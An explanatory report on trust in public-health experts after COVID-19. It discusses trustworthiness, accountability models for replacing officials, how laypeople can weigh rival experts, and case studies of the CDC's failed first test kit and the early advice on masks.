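# Trust in Experts After COVID-19, and Who Should Repair Institutions That Failed

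## The pandemic response, and what trust and accountability mean

COVID-19, the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, appeared in China at the end of 2019 and reached most of the world within a few months. Governments closed schools and businesses, told people to stay at home and wear masks, and later offered new vaccines. For much of this they relied on public-health agencies and scientific advisers, whose work ordinary citizens could not check. Some of the advice and some of the agencies' own decisions were wrong. People in several countries have argued ever since about how far those bodies still deserve trust and who should repair them: the officials who were in charge, their critics, or outsiders to the dispute.

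### The main bodies and who could overrule them

Three of the main American bodies belong to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose secretary answers to the president. One is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the others are the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The CDC tracks disease, runs laboratories, develops test kits and writes health guidance. It is not primarily a regulator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)* (2025). States and localities administer many US public-health laws and programmes, and the CDC influences them mainly by advising them, lending them staff and funding them. In fiscal year 2023 it awarded 6,982 grants worth more than $12.6 billion, most of them to government bodies. States usually share disease data with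 the CDC under voluntary agreements.

The CDC can issue some binding orders under its quarantine powers, but lawyers disagree about how far those powers extend. The Congressional Research Service's *Scope of CDC Authority Under Section 361* describes two plausible readings of the statute. The narrow reading allows only steps needed to enforce a quarantine, while the broader one might let the agency require masks to stop infection from crossing state lines. The National Academies' *Improving the CDC Quarantine Station Network's Response to Emerging Threats* (2022) reports that opponents challenged many of the CDC's pandemic orders in court and that judges blocked some of them.

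The FDA decides which drugs, vaccines and medical tests may go on sale, and in an emergency it can authorise them on less evidence than usual. The NIH funds and conducts biomedical research. It is not a regulator, but Anthony Fauci, who led its infectious-disease institute, became one of the best-known public advisers of the pandemic.

The health secretary could overrule all three agencies, and in 2020 Alex Azar, then secretary, overruled the FDA. He took away its power to check the quality of COVID-19 tests that laboratories developed for their own use, over the objections of its head, Stephen Hahn, according to Politico reporting summarised in KFF Health News' *Azar Reportedly Reversed FDA Chief On Testing Policy* (2020). Azar also began to require his own signature on new FDA rules, as Health Policy Watch's *US Health Secretary Will Now Sign Off On New Rules* reported. A secretary can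 legally direct his agencies, but it is hard to say when direction becomes interference. In 2022 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the CDC, the FDA and the NIH had no procedures that defined political interference in scientific decisions or told staff how to report it. Experts whom GAO later convened drew the line at pressure that distorts or misuses the science behind a decision.

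The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, gathers reports of outbreaks, publishes guidance and can declare an international emergency, but it cannot compel a government to follow its recommendations. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has even less formal power. The government's chief scientific adviser chairs it, its membership changes from meeting to meeting, and it gives ministers a consensus view on scientific matters only. Ministers weigh that view against economic and social considerations, then decide.

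With authority spread this widely, it is often hard to say who was responsible for a given failure. In *Governing the Pandemic*, a study of the first year, the crisis management scholars Boin, McConnell and 't Hart (2021) expected this to hamper any reckoning. The crisis crossed sectors, levels of government and national borders, but the procedures for holding officials accountable mostly cover only one jurisdiction.

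### From January 2020 to May 2023

The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of U.S. Domestic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, 2020) and declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Two days later the world had just over 12,000 known cases and 259 deaths. The WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. By 18 March the United States had reported more than 7,500 cases, which the Congressional Research Service (2020) thought an underestimate because tests were scarce, and the White House was advising Americans to avoid gatherings of ten or more. Britain went into lockdown on 23 March. Many countries relaxed their rules over the summer and tightened them again when infections rose in the autumn. By the end of the year nearly two million people had died. British and American regulators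 authorised the first vaccines in December 2020. Mass vaccination followed in 2021, alongside new, more infectious variants, and most Western governments dropped their remaining restrictions during 2022. The WHO ended its international emergency on 5 May 2023, and the American federal emergency expired on 11 May.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In this report, trust means willingness to rely on a person or organization whose work one cannot check. A person or organization is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and concerned for those who rely on it. People can trust an organization that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is.

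In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill objected to the common call to rebuild trust. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she said, citing the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff as people who had trusted too much. She thinks the proper aim is for people to place and refuse trust intelligently. Mistrust can also be misplaced. In an earlier lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill described parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than the diseases.

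In *Trusting Politicians, Trusting Experts*, O'Neill (2020) applied the distinction between trust and trustworthiness to the pandemic. Some commentators feared that the public's low opinion of politicians would spread to the scientists who now stood beside them. Writing in July 2020, O'Neill saw little evidence of this, but the crisis was only a few months old, so her forecast carries little weight now. She also thought the worry misdirected, because polls about trust cannot show who deserves it, and that point does not depend on her forecast. Pollsters ask about attitudes to a whole class, such as doctors or journalists, and people can hold those attitudes whatever the evidence. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are.

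A fall in trust after a failure is therefore not necessarily harmful. Someone who relied less on an agency's laboratories after learning that it had botched a laboratory test was judging well. Harm comes when the same person also stops believing sound advice on another subject, or when an agency regains its poll ratings without fixing anything.

### Competence, honesty and goodwill

Philosophers usually give three grounds for trusting an expert: they know the subject (competence), say what they believe (honesty) and care about the listener's interests (goodwill). The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that only things with wills can have goodwill, but she counts firms and government bodies among them.

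Bennett (2020), in *Should I Do as I'm Told?*, explains why goodwill mattered so much in the pandemic. He starts from fellow philosopher John Hardwig's rule for believing experts: if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe a claim, then A has good reasons to believe it too. A patient who knows her doctor is competent and sincere can therefore accept the doctor's estimate that resuscitation saves 20 per cent of people whose hearts stop outside hospital.

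The rule fails when the expert makes a recommendation rather than a claim. Suppose the doctor, having watched too many families suffer through failed resuscitation attempts, then advises the patient to sign a form refusing resuscitation. That experience may give the doctor good reason to offer the advice, but it gives the patient no reason to sign if she wants her life preserved at all costs. Bennett's amended rule therefore requires good reasons to think that B's advice is based on A's interests. This stricter requirement applied to most of the advice public-health agencies gave in 2020, because they were telling people what to do as well as what was true.

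This is hard to apply to an epidemic. Boin and his co-authors call COVID-19 a "solidarity crisis" because the disease did not directly threaten most of the people whom governments asked to make sacrifices. A healthy student who stayed at home was mainly protecting other people. Bennett's idea of an interest is broad enough to include what a person values, so the student may still have had reason to comply, but only if she cared about the people she was protecting and believed that the advisers had given some weight to her own losses.

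The pandemic strained each of the three grounds. The CDC's competence came into question when its first COVID-19 test kit failed. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)* (Sekar, 2024), a history by a Congressional Research Service analyst, lists this failure among the main reasons for Congress's scrutiny of the agency. Sekar also reports that critics questioned the CDC's goodwill, because they thought some of its guidance favoured particular interest groups. This allegation concerns motive, so it is much harder to settle than whether a test worked.

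The British example concerns honesty. Ministers said they were "following the science", and from 12 March 2020 the prime minister gave press briefings with the chief medical officer and the chief scientific adviser on either side of him. Bennett thought it very much open to question whether the government was following the science, and he pointed out that there was no single scientific view on what to do. If the choices were in fact political, the slogan misled people about who was making them. He warned that citizens who found this out would have good reason to doubt the next policy a government justified in the same way.

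Who can repair trust also depends on why people lost it. Officials who made a technical mistake can often explain and correct it themselves. But if they are accused of misleading people, the public will doubt their explanation as much as the original statement.

### Accountability and turnover

Most people cannot inspect a laboratory or an epidemiological model, so they need indirect evidence of trustworthiness. O'Neill treats accountability as one source of it. The political scientist Mark Bovens gives the fullest definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, where he describes a relationship between an actor, such as an official or agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. It must also be possible for the actor to face a penalty, even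 if none is imposed. Publishing documents does not meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine them.

According to O'Neill, accountability gives officials a reason to behave well and gives everyone else evidence for deciding whom to believe. She also noticed that reported trust had fallen during decades of stricter accountability. She attributes this partly to some systems rewarding the wrong behaviour and others producing reports that laypeople cannot use. An inquiry could therefore improve an agency without helping the public judge it.

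People often confuse accountability with sanctions and turnover. A sanction is a penalty for past conduct, meant to give officials a reason to act well. Turnover means replacing the people in charge, or the body itself, whether or not anyone is penalized. During the pandemic there were cases of both, of each without the other, and of neither.

| | Kept in post | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Punished** | New Zealand, April 2020: the health minister broke lockdown rules, lost his other portfolio and dropped to the bottom of the cabinet rankings, but went on running health | Victoria, Australia, 2020: the health minister and several senior officials had to resign over mismanaged hotel quarantine |
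| **Unpunished** | New South Wales, Australia, 2020: an inquiry bluntly criticised the handling of an infected cruise ship, and the health minister and health staff kept their jobs | United States, January 2021: the CDC's director left when a new president chose his own, a change that required no finding of fault |

The two Australian cases show that penalties are only loosely tied to criticism. Both states had serious failures and critical inquiries, but only Victoria's minister left office. Boin and colleagues, who describe both cases, attribute such differences to institutions, timing, the presence of scapegoats and the political credit an office-holder brings into the crisis.

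In New Zealand, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern publicly explained why she kept her health minister, David Clark. She said that she would normally have dismissed him and that he did "need to pay a price", as CNN (2020) reported. But she said that fighting the virus required "an intimate knowledge of our health system", according to Newshub's *Jacinda Ardern justifies not sacking Health Minister David Clark* (2020). Her reasoning treats the penalty and the replacement as separate decisions with separate consequences. This argument is suited to the middle of an emergency and weakens as the emergency passes. Clark left the post that July, after failures in the country's border quarantine. He formally resigned, though Boin and colleagues call it a sacking, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart.

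Accountability can be present or absent in any of the four cells. An inquiry examined and judged the conduct of the officials in New South Wales, but they lost nothing as a result. An agency head who leaves with a change of government may never have to explain anything.

### Three candidates for the cleanup

Cleanup means finding out what went wrong, repairing the harm and rebuilding the institution. Incumbents, the officials and advisers who were in charge when the failure happened, have an obvious claim to the job because they know where the records are, which procedures exist only on paper and which staff can fix them. But they would be judging themselves. In 2022 the CDC's director began an internal review and reorganisation of this kind, called Moving Forward. Sekar notes that the agency acknowledged some of the problems that outside investigators had raised, including a culture too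 academic and slow for an emergency. Some public-health associations asked Congress to let the CDC finish before legislating. Incumbents are tempted to stop at the faults that are comfortable to admit, and Boin and colleagues describe the usual defence against going further, which is to insist that the system is not really broken and that any proposed cure would be worse.

Critics do not have that conflict of interest, because they have no decisions to protect, and they may have seen the fault early. But they may have made predictions and proposals that they would like the findings to confirm. Boin and colleagues observed within the first year that everyone could use COVID-19 to argue for policy shifts "they had been advocating for some time". Supporters of larger government saw the pandemic as a case for it, and conspiracy theorists saw a case against the "deep state". A critic who takes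 over the agency also becomes an incumbent with new decisions to defend.

Independent outsiders have neither set of decisions to defend. In an open letter in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, a group of Spanish doctors asked for an impartial evaluation by national and international experts. In the United States, some reformers proposed an external advisory group to evaluate the CDC. But outsiders must first learn the system, often from the people they are investigating, and a short deadline or small budget limits how much they can learn. Many also cannot enforce their recommendations. Bovens points out that ombudsmen and audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements, but they usually depend on a parliament to press the minister, who then has to press the agency.

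An inquiry's independence also depends on who sets its terms. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House resisted an independent commission, and fourteen months passed before one was created. The commission's report still led to a reform of the American intelligence agencies. Boin and colleagues cite research that finds post-crisis inquiries fairly effective as a way of learning, despite their reputation as mostly symbolic.

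## Theory: when replacing officials after a failure helps

Dismissing officials who fail can improve government in two ways. The threat of dismissal may make officials work harder, which political economists call sanctioning, and the dismissal itself may put someone better in the post, which they call selection. They have studied both effects mainly with mathematical models of elections, where voters dismiss officials. These results apply only roughly to agency heads, who usually answer to a minister or president with interests of their own.

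### Sanctioning and selection

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn 1986) provides the standard model of sanctioning. Voters in earlier theories compared candidates' promises, but in this model they judge the incumbent on results. They set a standard in advance and re-elect her if she meets it. The incumbent sees how favourable conditions are before deciding how hard to work, while voters see only the outcome. If the standard is low, she can meet it with little effort, but if it is very high, she will stop trying whenever conditions are bad because she expects to lose the job anyway.

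All officials in this model are equally able, so voters gain nothing by carrying out the threat to replace one who fails, because the replacement will behave exactly as the old official did. The economists Maskin and Tirole point out in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) that voters in such models are indifferent between the incumbent and a challenger once the results are in. The threat disciplines officials only if these indifferent voters happen to punish failure.

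In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), the political scientist James Fearon describes a conflict between sanctioning officials for failure and selecting better ones. If officials differ in ability or motives, a failure is evidence about which kind the public has, and voters who look ahead will keep whoever seems likely to do better next time. This undermines the threat to dismiss anyone who fails, because voters will want to make an exception for an official they still prefer to the likely replacement, and an official who foresees the exception has less to fear. The two aims also conflict when an official worked as hard as she could but lacked the ability for the job. She does not deserve a penalty, yet the public may be better off without her.

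Even a pure sanctioning rule does not have to hold all officials to the same standard. Ferejohn concluded that voters should apply the same standard throughout an official's time in office. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment on his article, found a flaw in his analysis and showed that standards should become more lenient over time. Officials then work harder early on, because they would lose the prospect of an easier standard if they were voted out.

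### A worked example

Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who might run an agency are good at it, and that outsiders cannot tell which ones. In a hard crisis, a good official fails 40 per cent of the time and a bad one 80 per cent of the time. The incumbent has just failed in such a crisis. If 100 officials faced it, 28 of the 70 good ones and 24 of the 30 bad ones would fail. The chance that she is good is therefore 28 in 52, or about 54 per cent, down from 70 per cent before the failure.

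Her chance of failing in the next hard crisis is 0.54 × 0.4 + 0.46 × 0.8, or about 0.585. A newcomer from the same pool would fail with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.52. Replacing her therefore reduces the risk by about 0.065 if the newcomer already knows the job. If inexperience adds more than 0.065 to the newcomer's chance of failing, the public is better off keeping the official who failed. Maskin and Tirole list newcomers' need to learn the job among the reasons not to change officials as often as possible.

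The gain from replacing the official, before accounting for the newcomer's inexperience, is the difference between the two people's chances of being good (0.16) multiplied by the difference that being good makes (0.4). If either number is smaller, the case for replacement is weaker.

| Situation | Chance the incumbent is good | Incumbent fails next time | Newcomer fails next time | Replacement pays if inexperience adds less than |
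|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crisis, newcomer from the same pool | 0.54 | 0.585 | 0.52 | 0.065 |
| Extreme crisis (good officials fail with probability 0.7), next one just as bad | 0.67 | 0.733 | 0.73 | 0.003 |
| Extreme crisis, next one merely hard | 0.67 | 0.532 | 0.52 | 0.012 |
| Hard crisis, newcomer from a pool that is only half good | 0.54 | 0.585 | 0.60 | Never pays |

In the extreme crisis almost everyone fails, so failure is only weak evidence against the incumbent. Her chance of being good falls only from 0.7 to 0.67, and almost any harm from a successor's inexperience outweighs the gain from replacing her.

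In the last row, the appointing politician picks the newcomer for something other than ability, such as personal loyalty or a record of dissent from the previous leadership. If that reduces the share of good candidates from 70 to 50 per cent, replacement raises the risk even if inexperience does no harm. The break-even share is 54 per cent, the probability that the incumbent is good. Dissent can be a sign of ability if the dissenter foresaw the failure for good reasons, and selecting for it then improves the pool. But a government that selects for dissent as such will also get people who were wrong in the other direction.

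These probabilities are invented, so the thresholds do not apply to any real agency, but they illustrate how sanctioning and selection can require opposite decisions. Suppose an official's record is so good that the public puts her chance of being good at 0.9. One failure in a hard crisis lowers it to about 0.82, which is still above a newcomer's 0.7. A public that cares only about selection therefore keeps her, and if she knows this in advance, the threat of dismissal gives her no reason to prepare. To preserve that threat, the public has to dismiss her and accept a successor who is less likely to be good.

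People also tend to misjudge how hard the crisis was. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2017), in *Fundamental Errors in the Voting Booth*, build on the psychological finding that people attribute too much of others' behaviour to character and too little to luck or circumstances. In the example, a public that mistakes an extreme crisis for a merely hard one will put the incumbent's chance of being good at 0.54 when it should be 0.67. Glaeser and Ponzetto's models imply that this error can help with sanctioning, because politicians behave better when they know that voters will give them full credit for good conduct. But it can also hurt selection, because voters choose worse leaders.

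An inquiry can also provide much stronger evidence than the failure alone. Suppose it finds that the agency made a specific error that good officials make with probability 0.1 and bad ones with probability 0.6. The chance that the incumbent is good then falls to 0.28, and replacing her reduces the risk in the next hard crisis by about 0.17. Waiting for such a finding may be better than dismissing her quickly, provided officials co-operate with the inquiry. They have less reason to co-operate if they expect to lose their jobs over what they tell it, which is the main argument for no-blame investigations.

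The argument so far assumes that new officials behave as their predecessors did, but they may not. Kartik and Van Weelden (2018), in *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, study politicians who act partly to build a reputation. A newly elected politician can be under more pressure to do this than one whom voters already know. That pressure is a further reason to replace the incumbent if it leads newcomers to do good work, but a reason to keep her if it leads them to do whatever looks good.

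### Pandering when results are slow

Maskin and Tirole call it pandering when an official chooses what is popular over what she knows to be right. Their model has two periods, and in each the official in office chooses between two actions, one of which is right for the public. Voters think one action is more likely to be right, say with probability 0.6. The official knows which one is. With probability 0.7, she wants what the voters would want if they knew what she knows. The voters decide whether to keep her for the second period before they can see how her first choice turned out.

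If she values another term more than getting her way now, she takes the popular action regardless of what she knows. Her expertise goes unused in the first period, and voters learn nothing about her from her choice. The expected number of right decisions is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 out of two. An official with guaranteed tenure would follow her own judgement both times, which gives 1.4. If the official cares less about office, she follows her own judgement even with an election coming, and voters can use her choice as weak evidence about her aims, which raises the expected number to about 1.44. With these numbers, the power to remove officials lowers the expected number of right decisions by 0.1 when they badly want to stay and raises it by about 0.04 when they do not.

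Faster feedback helps a good deal. Suppose an official values another term twice as much as getting her way now. If voters have a better than even chance of learning in time whether her decision was right, she makes the right decision whatever her own aims, because that is how she keeps her job, and the expected score is 1.7. If their chance is below one in four, all officials may still pander. In between, officials who share the public's aims do the right thing, and the others do so only sometimes.

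Pandemic decisions fell at both ends of this range. Laboratories quickly found that the CDC's first test kit did not work. To judge whether another term of school closures did more good than harm, researchers had to estimate the infections avoided and the learning lost, and they were still trying to do so years later. Maskin and Tirole's result suggests that the threat of removal could do some good in laboratory work like the test kit, but would mostly encourage officials to pander on school closures.

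They also allow for the cost of finding out which action is right. An official who risks her job by acting on an unpopular finding has less reason to pay for research and more reason to pay for an opinion poll. They conclude that technical decisions may be best left to judges or appointed officials with secure tenure, two groups they treat as equivalent. As evidence that tenure matters, they cite Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne's finding that people file more employment-discrimination charges in US states where judges face re-election. This fits the theory but is indirect evidence, because a higher filing rate does not show that any judge ruled wrongly.

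Besides secure tenure, they recommend giving unelected officials less discretion than elected ones and leaving the most important decisions to politicians, partly because a politician with a strong view on an important question is less likely to give it up to win votes. A lockdown is both highly technical and about as important as peacetime decisions get. The obvious answer is to divide the work between scientists and ministers, as Britain tried to do with SAGE. But voters can judge the ministers' part only if they know what it was, and the phrase "following the science" obscured that.

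An agency head's relevant audience is often the person who can dismiss her. Maskin and Tirole leave appointed officials' supervisors out of their model for simplicity, but by the model's logic, an agency head would pander more to a president's beliefs than to the public's. An administration that appoints officials for loyalty and dismisses them easily would then get both a worse pool of officials and more pandering.

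Maskin and Tirole also find a role for independent evaluators such as GAO, which reduce pandering by making voters more likely to learn in time whether a decision was right. This works only if the official can lose her job, since otherwise the report changes nothing for her. The evaluators should have secure posts, because they might pander too if they needed public approval. Maskin and Tirole call this last argument tentative. If it holds, outsiders are better placed to investigate a failure than to run the agency afterwards.

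### Voters reward relief and ignore preparedness

Pandering matters most where good work is hard to see, and disaster preparation is mostly invisible until a disaster comes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested how American voters respond to such preparation. They matched presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending and disaster damage in each county. They compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties, such as wealth or flood risk, do not distort the results.

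Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on the vote, yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. The larger figure depends on assumptions about interest rates and how fast defences wear out. Both figures are averages, so the next dollar would probably prevent less damage.

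The best clue to why voters did not respond to preparedness spending is that they rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and ignored money for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is of the shared kind. Confusion about which president deserved the credit is not a good explanation, because voters did not respond even to preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Spending in the year before an election also did not count for more than earlier spending.

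Malhotra later applied the result to COVID-19 in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. He thought politicians' incentives could plausibly explain much of the United States' poor preparation for a pandemic. That is an extrapolation, because the original data cover floods, storms, earthquakes and similar events.

Researchers disagree about whether such voting is irrational. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, meaning unwilling to spend on a disaster before it happens. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that voters' preferences cannot be inferred from election returns. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent would put prevention before relief, while 20 per cent preferred the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government agreed with putting prevention first,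 and majorities of the same groups said the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like COVID-19.

Survey respondents can favour prevention without giving anything up. Gilens and colleagues address this problem by looking at ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed about as often as other measures. But a ballot measure asks voters directly about the spending, unlike an ordinary election. The two findings could therefore both be right. People may support prevention when asked about it, but fail to reward it because they never hear that it happened. Gilens and colleagues also suggest this explanation, and add that officials may not bother to publicise prevention if they underestimate public support for it.

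Gailmard and Patty (2019) show in *Preventing Prevention* that even fully rational voters could behave this way. In their model, voters do not know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. Voters might distrust an incumbent who spends more if they suspect that the money will be wasted or go to favoured interests. But people in the survey by Gilens and colleagues did not find the risk of corruption an especially compelling reason to prefer relief to prevention, which is some evidence against that explanation.

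Better-informed voters would not necessarily solve the problem. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014) argues that making voters more informed or rational also changes how politicians act, and that the combined effect can leave voters better or worse off.

Whether replacing officials helps depends less on whether voters are irrational than on whether they notice preparation at all. If they don't notice it, they blame the official in charge when an outbreak arrives for stockpiles and laboratories that her predecessors neglected. Her failure is then weak evidence about her, as in the extreme crisis above. Dismissing her also gives her successor little reason to prepare, because the next emergency will probably come after he has left.

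### How a layperson can choose between rival experts

The worked example assumed that people know how good the pool of newcomers is. In practice, when a critic offers to replace an incumbent, the public has to decide which of two rival experts to believe, usually without being able to check either. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) proposed five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the arguments the rivals exchange, the number of other experts on each side, third parties' appraisals of the rivals, the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

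A dispute from October 2020 is a fair test of all five. In the Great Barrington Declaration, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff, then at Harvard, proposed "focused protection". People at low risk would live normally and build up immunity, while society shielded the old and vulnerable. Later that month a group of researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, which called the idea a dangerous fallacy.

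Goldman suggests that novices who can't follow the technical arguments watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves objections standing, that is some evidence that the first knows more. In the dispute over the Great Barrington Declaration, both sides had answers. Critics said that nobody could isolate the vulnerable from a virus that was spreading freely around them. The Great Barrington Declaration proposed frequent testing of nursing-home staff and grocery deliveries for retired people, and its defenders replied that lockdowns were doing great harm while failing to protect the old. The test also requires a sustained debate that the novice can watch from start to finish, but most people saw only fragments on television and social media. Goldman also warns that a quick, polished speaker can look better informed than she is.

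Counting signatures did not help much either. The declaration gathered far more than the memorandum, but anyone could sign it online, and reporters soon found invented names among the supposed medical signatories. Goldman's deeper objection, which applies to real experts too, is that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when she is right than when she is wrong. Suppose the first expert endorses a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. If an equally reliable second expert independently endorses it, the odds rise to sixteen times the original. But if he repeats whatever she believes, he would have agreed with her whether or not she was right, and the odds stay at four times the original.

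David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. He still agrees that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea. A novice in 2020 had the further problem that she could not tell how many signatories on either side had examined the evidence for themselves.

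The two sides had nearly equal credentials, since professors at leading universities signed both documents. Appraisals by senior figures might have broken the tie. Francis Collins, then head of the NIH, described the declaration in a private email as the work of "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a published rebuttal. He was well qualified to judge, but he was also a leader of the official response that they were attacking. Goldman's test works best when appraisers have no part in the dispute, but most senior figures are involved when the dispute is about national policy.

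On interests and biases, Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit funding and 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A free-market institute had hosted the meeting that produced the declaration, and the declaration's opponents emphasised this. But many of them had publicly defended lockdowns and had their own reputations to protect. The test gives a clear answer when only one expert has a motive to mislead. Goldman thinks a bias shared across a whole field is more serious, because it also affects the other experts and the appraisers, and a novice will struggle to detect it.

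Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. A novice cannot predict an eclipse, but she can see whether the astronomer's prediction was right. Some pandemic claims could be checked this way. In March 2020 Gupta's group published a model in which, under some assumptions, more than half of the British population might already have caught the virus. By July, antibody testing suggested that about 6 per cent of adults in England had been infected. The memorandum stressed that there was no evidence of lasting immunity after infection. Later studies found that infection gave strong protection against severe disease for most of a year.

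Claims like these give a novice some evidence, but none of them settles the main dispute. Knowing whether focused protection would have saved lives on balance would require comparing two versions of the same country in the same winter, one with the policy and one without it. Part of the disagreement was about how much the young should give up for the old, and a record of accurate prediction doesn't qualify anyone to decide that. Bennett's rule for advice applies here, so a listener would also need reason to think the expert had given proper weight to the listener's interests.

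## Inquiries and case studies: what agencies and advisers got wrong

Official investigators can demand emails, minutes and laboratory records that the public never sees, and they have settled some arguments about who got what wrong. Auditors reconstructed the failure of the CDC's first test kit almost day by day, and a British public inquiry has published nearly 800 pages on government decisions during the pandemic. But nobody has investigated the advice on masks or the slow acceptance of airborne spread in the same depth, so judgements about those rest mostly on public statements made at the time and the studies then available.

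### The CDC's first test kit

China published the virus's genome on 10 January 2020. The CDC had already assigned its Respiratory Virus Diagnostic Laboratory, which studied related coronaviruses, to develop a test. The laboratory had two or three scientists, a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000 and no procedures for manufacturing kits. On 15 January its lead scientist asked for about 20 more staff, but the laboratory eventually got help from about 13, some of them part-time. Most of what is known about the episode comes from *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's watchdog.

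The test kit contains short strands of DNA that bind to any of the virus's genetic material in a sample. A laboratory needs some of that material to check that a kit works, but the CDC had no patient samples, and outside manufacturers could not make a substitute for at least two weeks. The lead laboratory therefore pressed another CDC laboratory to make the viral material and the test ingredients at the same time. That laboratory normally kept the two jobs apart, because a trace of viral material in the ingredients can make a clean sample test positive. Its staff tried to prevent this by using separate rooms and machines. In December 2021, CDC scientists concluded that contamination during manufacturing had caused some false positives and that others were possibly due to a design flaw.

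Quality control should have caught the problem before the kits left Atlanta, but staff were using about four versions of the procedures, held in two incompatible document systems, and could not tell which was current. An internal CDC review blamed "inadequate document control", according to Michigan Public (2021). A final check on 6 February suggested that the kit could fail 33 per cent of the time, according to NPR's *CDC Report* (2020), but the CDC released it anyway. Within days, some state and local laboratories reported that they could not get the kits to work. The CDC sent a corrected version by 28 February.

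The auditors found no record that any manager had approved the development plan or discussed the science behind it, so it is hard to say who decided to take this risk. Managers told the auditors that they had trusted the laboratory's scientists because most managers were not scientists themselves. Like the public, they were relying on work they could not check, but it was their job to find someone who could. When the whole agency took over the response on 21 January, it set up a laboratory task force, but the task force only passed progress reports upwards.

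The CDC told the public little about the failure. The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported that the agency's director, Robert Redfield, declined to explain it to a congressional committee on 11 March because the health department was investigating. The CDC finished its first analysis that month and the department's lawyers finished theirs in June, but neither body published its findings. Americans learned of the 33 per cent figure from journalists in November.

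The failure set testing back about three weeks while the virus was spreading undetected. The FDA shares responsibility for the delay. Laboratories had no authorised alternative to the CDC's kit for weeks, according to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies came at a cost*. Nobody has a credible count of the infections that earlier testing would have prevented, because that depends on how officials would have used the results.

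An early summary of the government's investigation blamed the small laboratory. Reporters at BuzzFeed News disputed this after reading interviews with staff, and pointed to decades of neglect by Congress, presidents and CDC leaders. The audit largely supports the reporters' account. The CDC had written a quality manual for its infectious-disease laboratories in 2013 but set no deadline for adopting it, mainly because of the cost, and the lead laboratory had not adopted it by 2020. By the reasoning in the earlier worked example, the failure is weak evidence against the lead scientist, because a good scientist with the same staff and procedures might well have failed too. It is stronger evidence against the managers who left the manual optional for seven years.

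### The reversal on masks

On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. In the same message he wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public and that health workers needed them to care for the sick. In a television interview on 8 March, Fauci also advised against wearing masks. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people could not keep their distance. The WHO made a similar change on 5 June.

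Advisers had little good evidence for or against masks. Trials before the pandemic, mostly on influenza, had not shown a clear benefit from wearing them in the community. Even so, the WHO's 2019 guidance for influenza pandemics had conditionally recommended masks for healthy people in a severe outbreak because they might plausibly help. By April 2020 there was also better evidence that people without symptoms could pass the virus on, which gave apparently healthy people a reason to wear masks. Wearing home-made cloth masks did not take supplies from hospitals.

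In June 2020 Fauci said that the shortage of masks for health workers had been one reason for the original advice. Officials could have told people that masks might help a little but that nurses needed them more. That advice would have rested partly on other people's interests, and Bennett's rule suggests that listeners would then have had to decide whether they shared the concern for nurses. Adams instead made the factual claim that masks did not work. His defenders can fairly say that the evidence changed, but because the shortage also influenced the original advice, outsiders cannot tell how much of the reversal came from new evidence and how much from better supplies.

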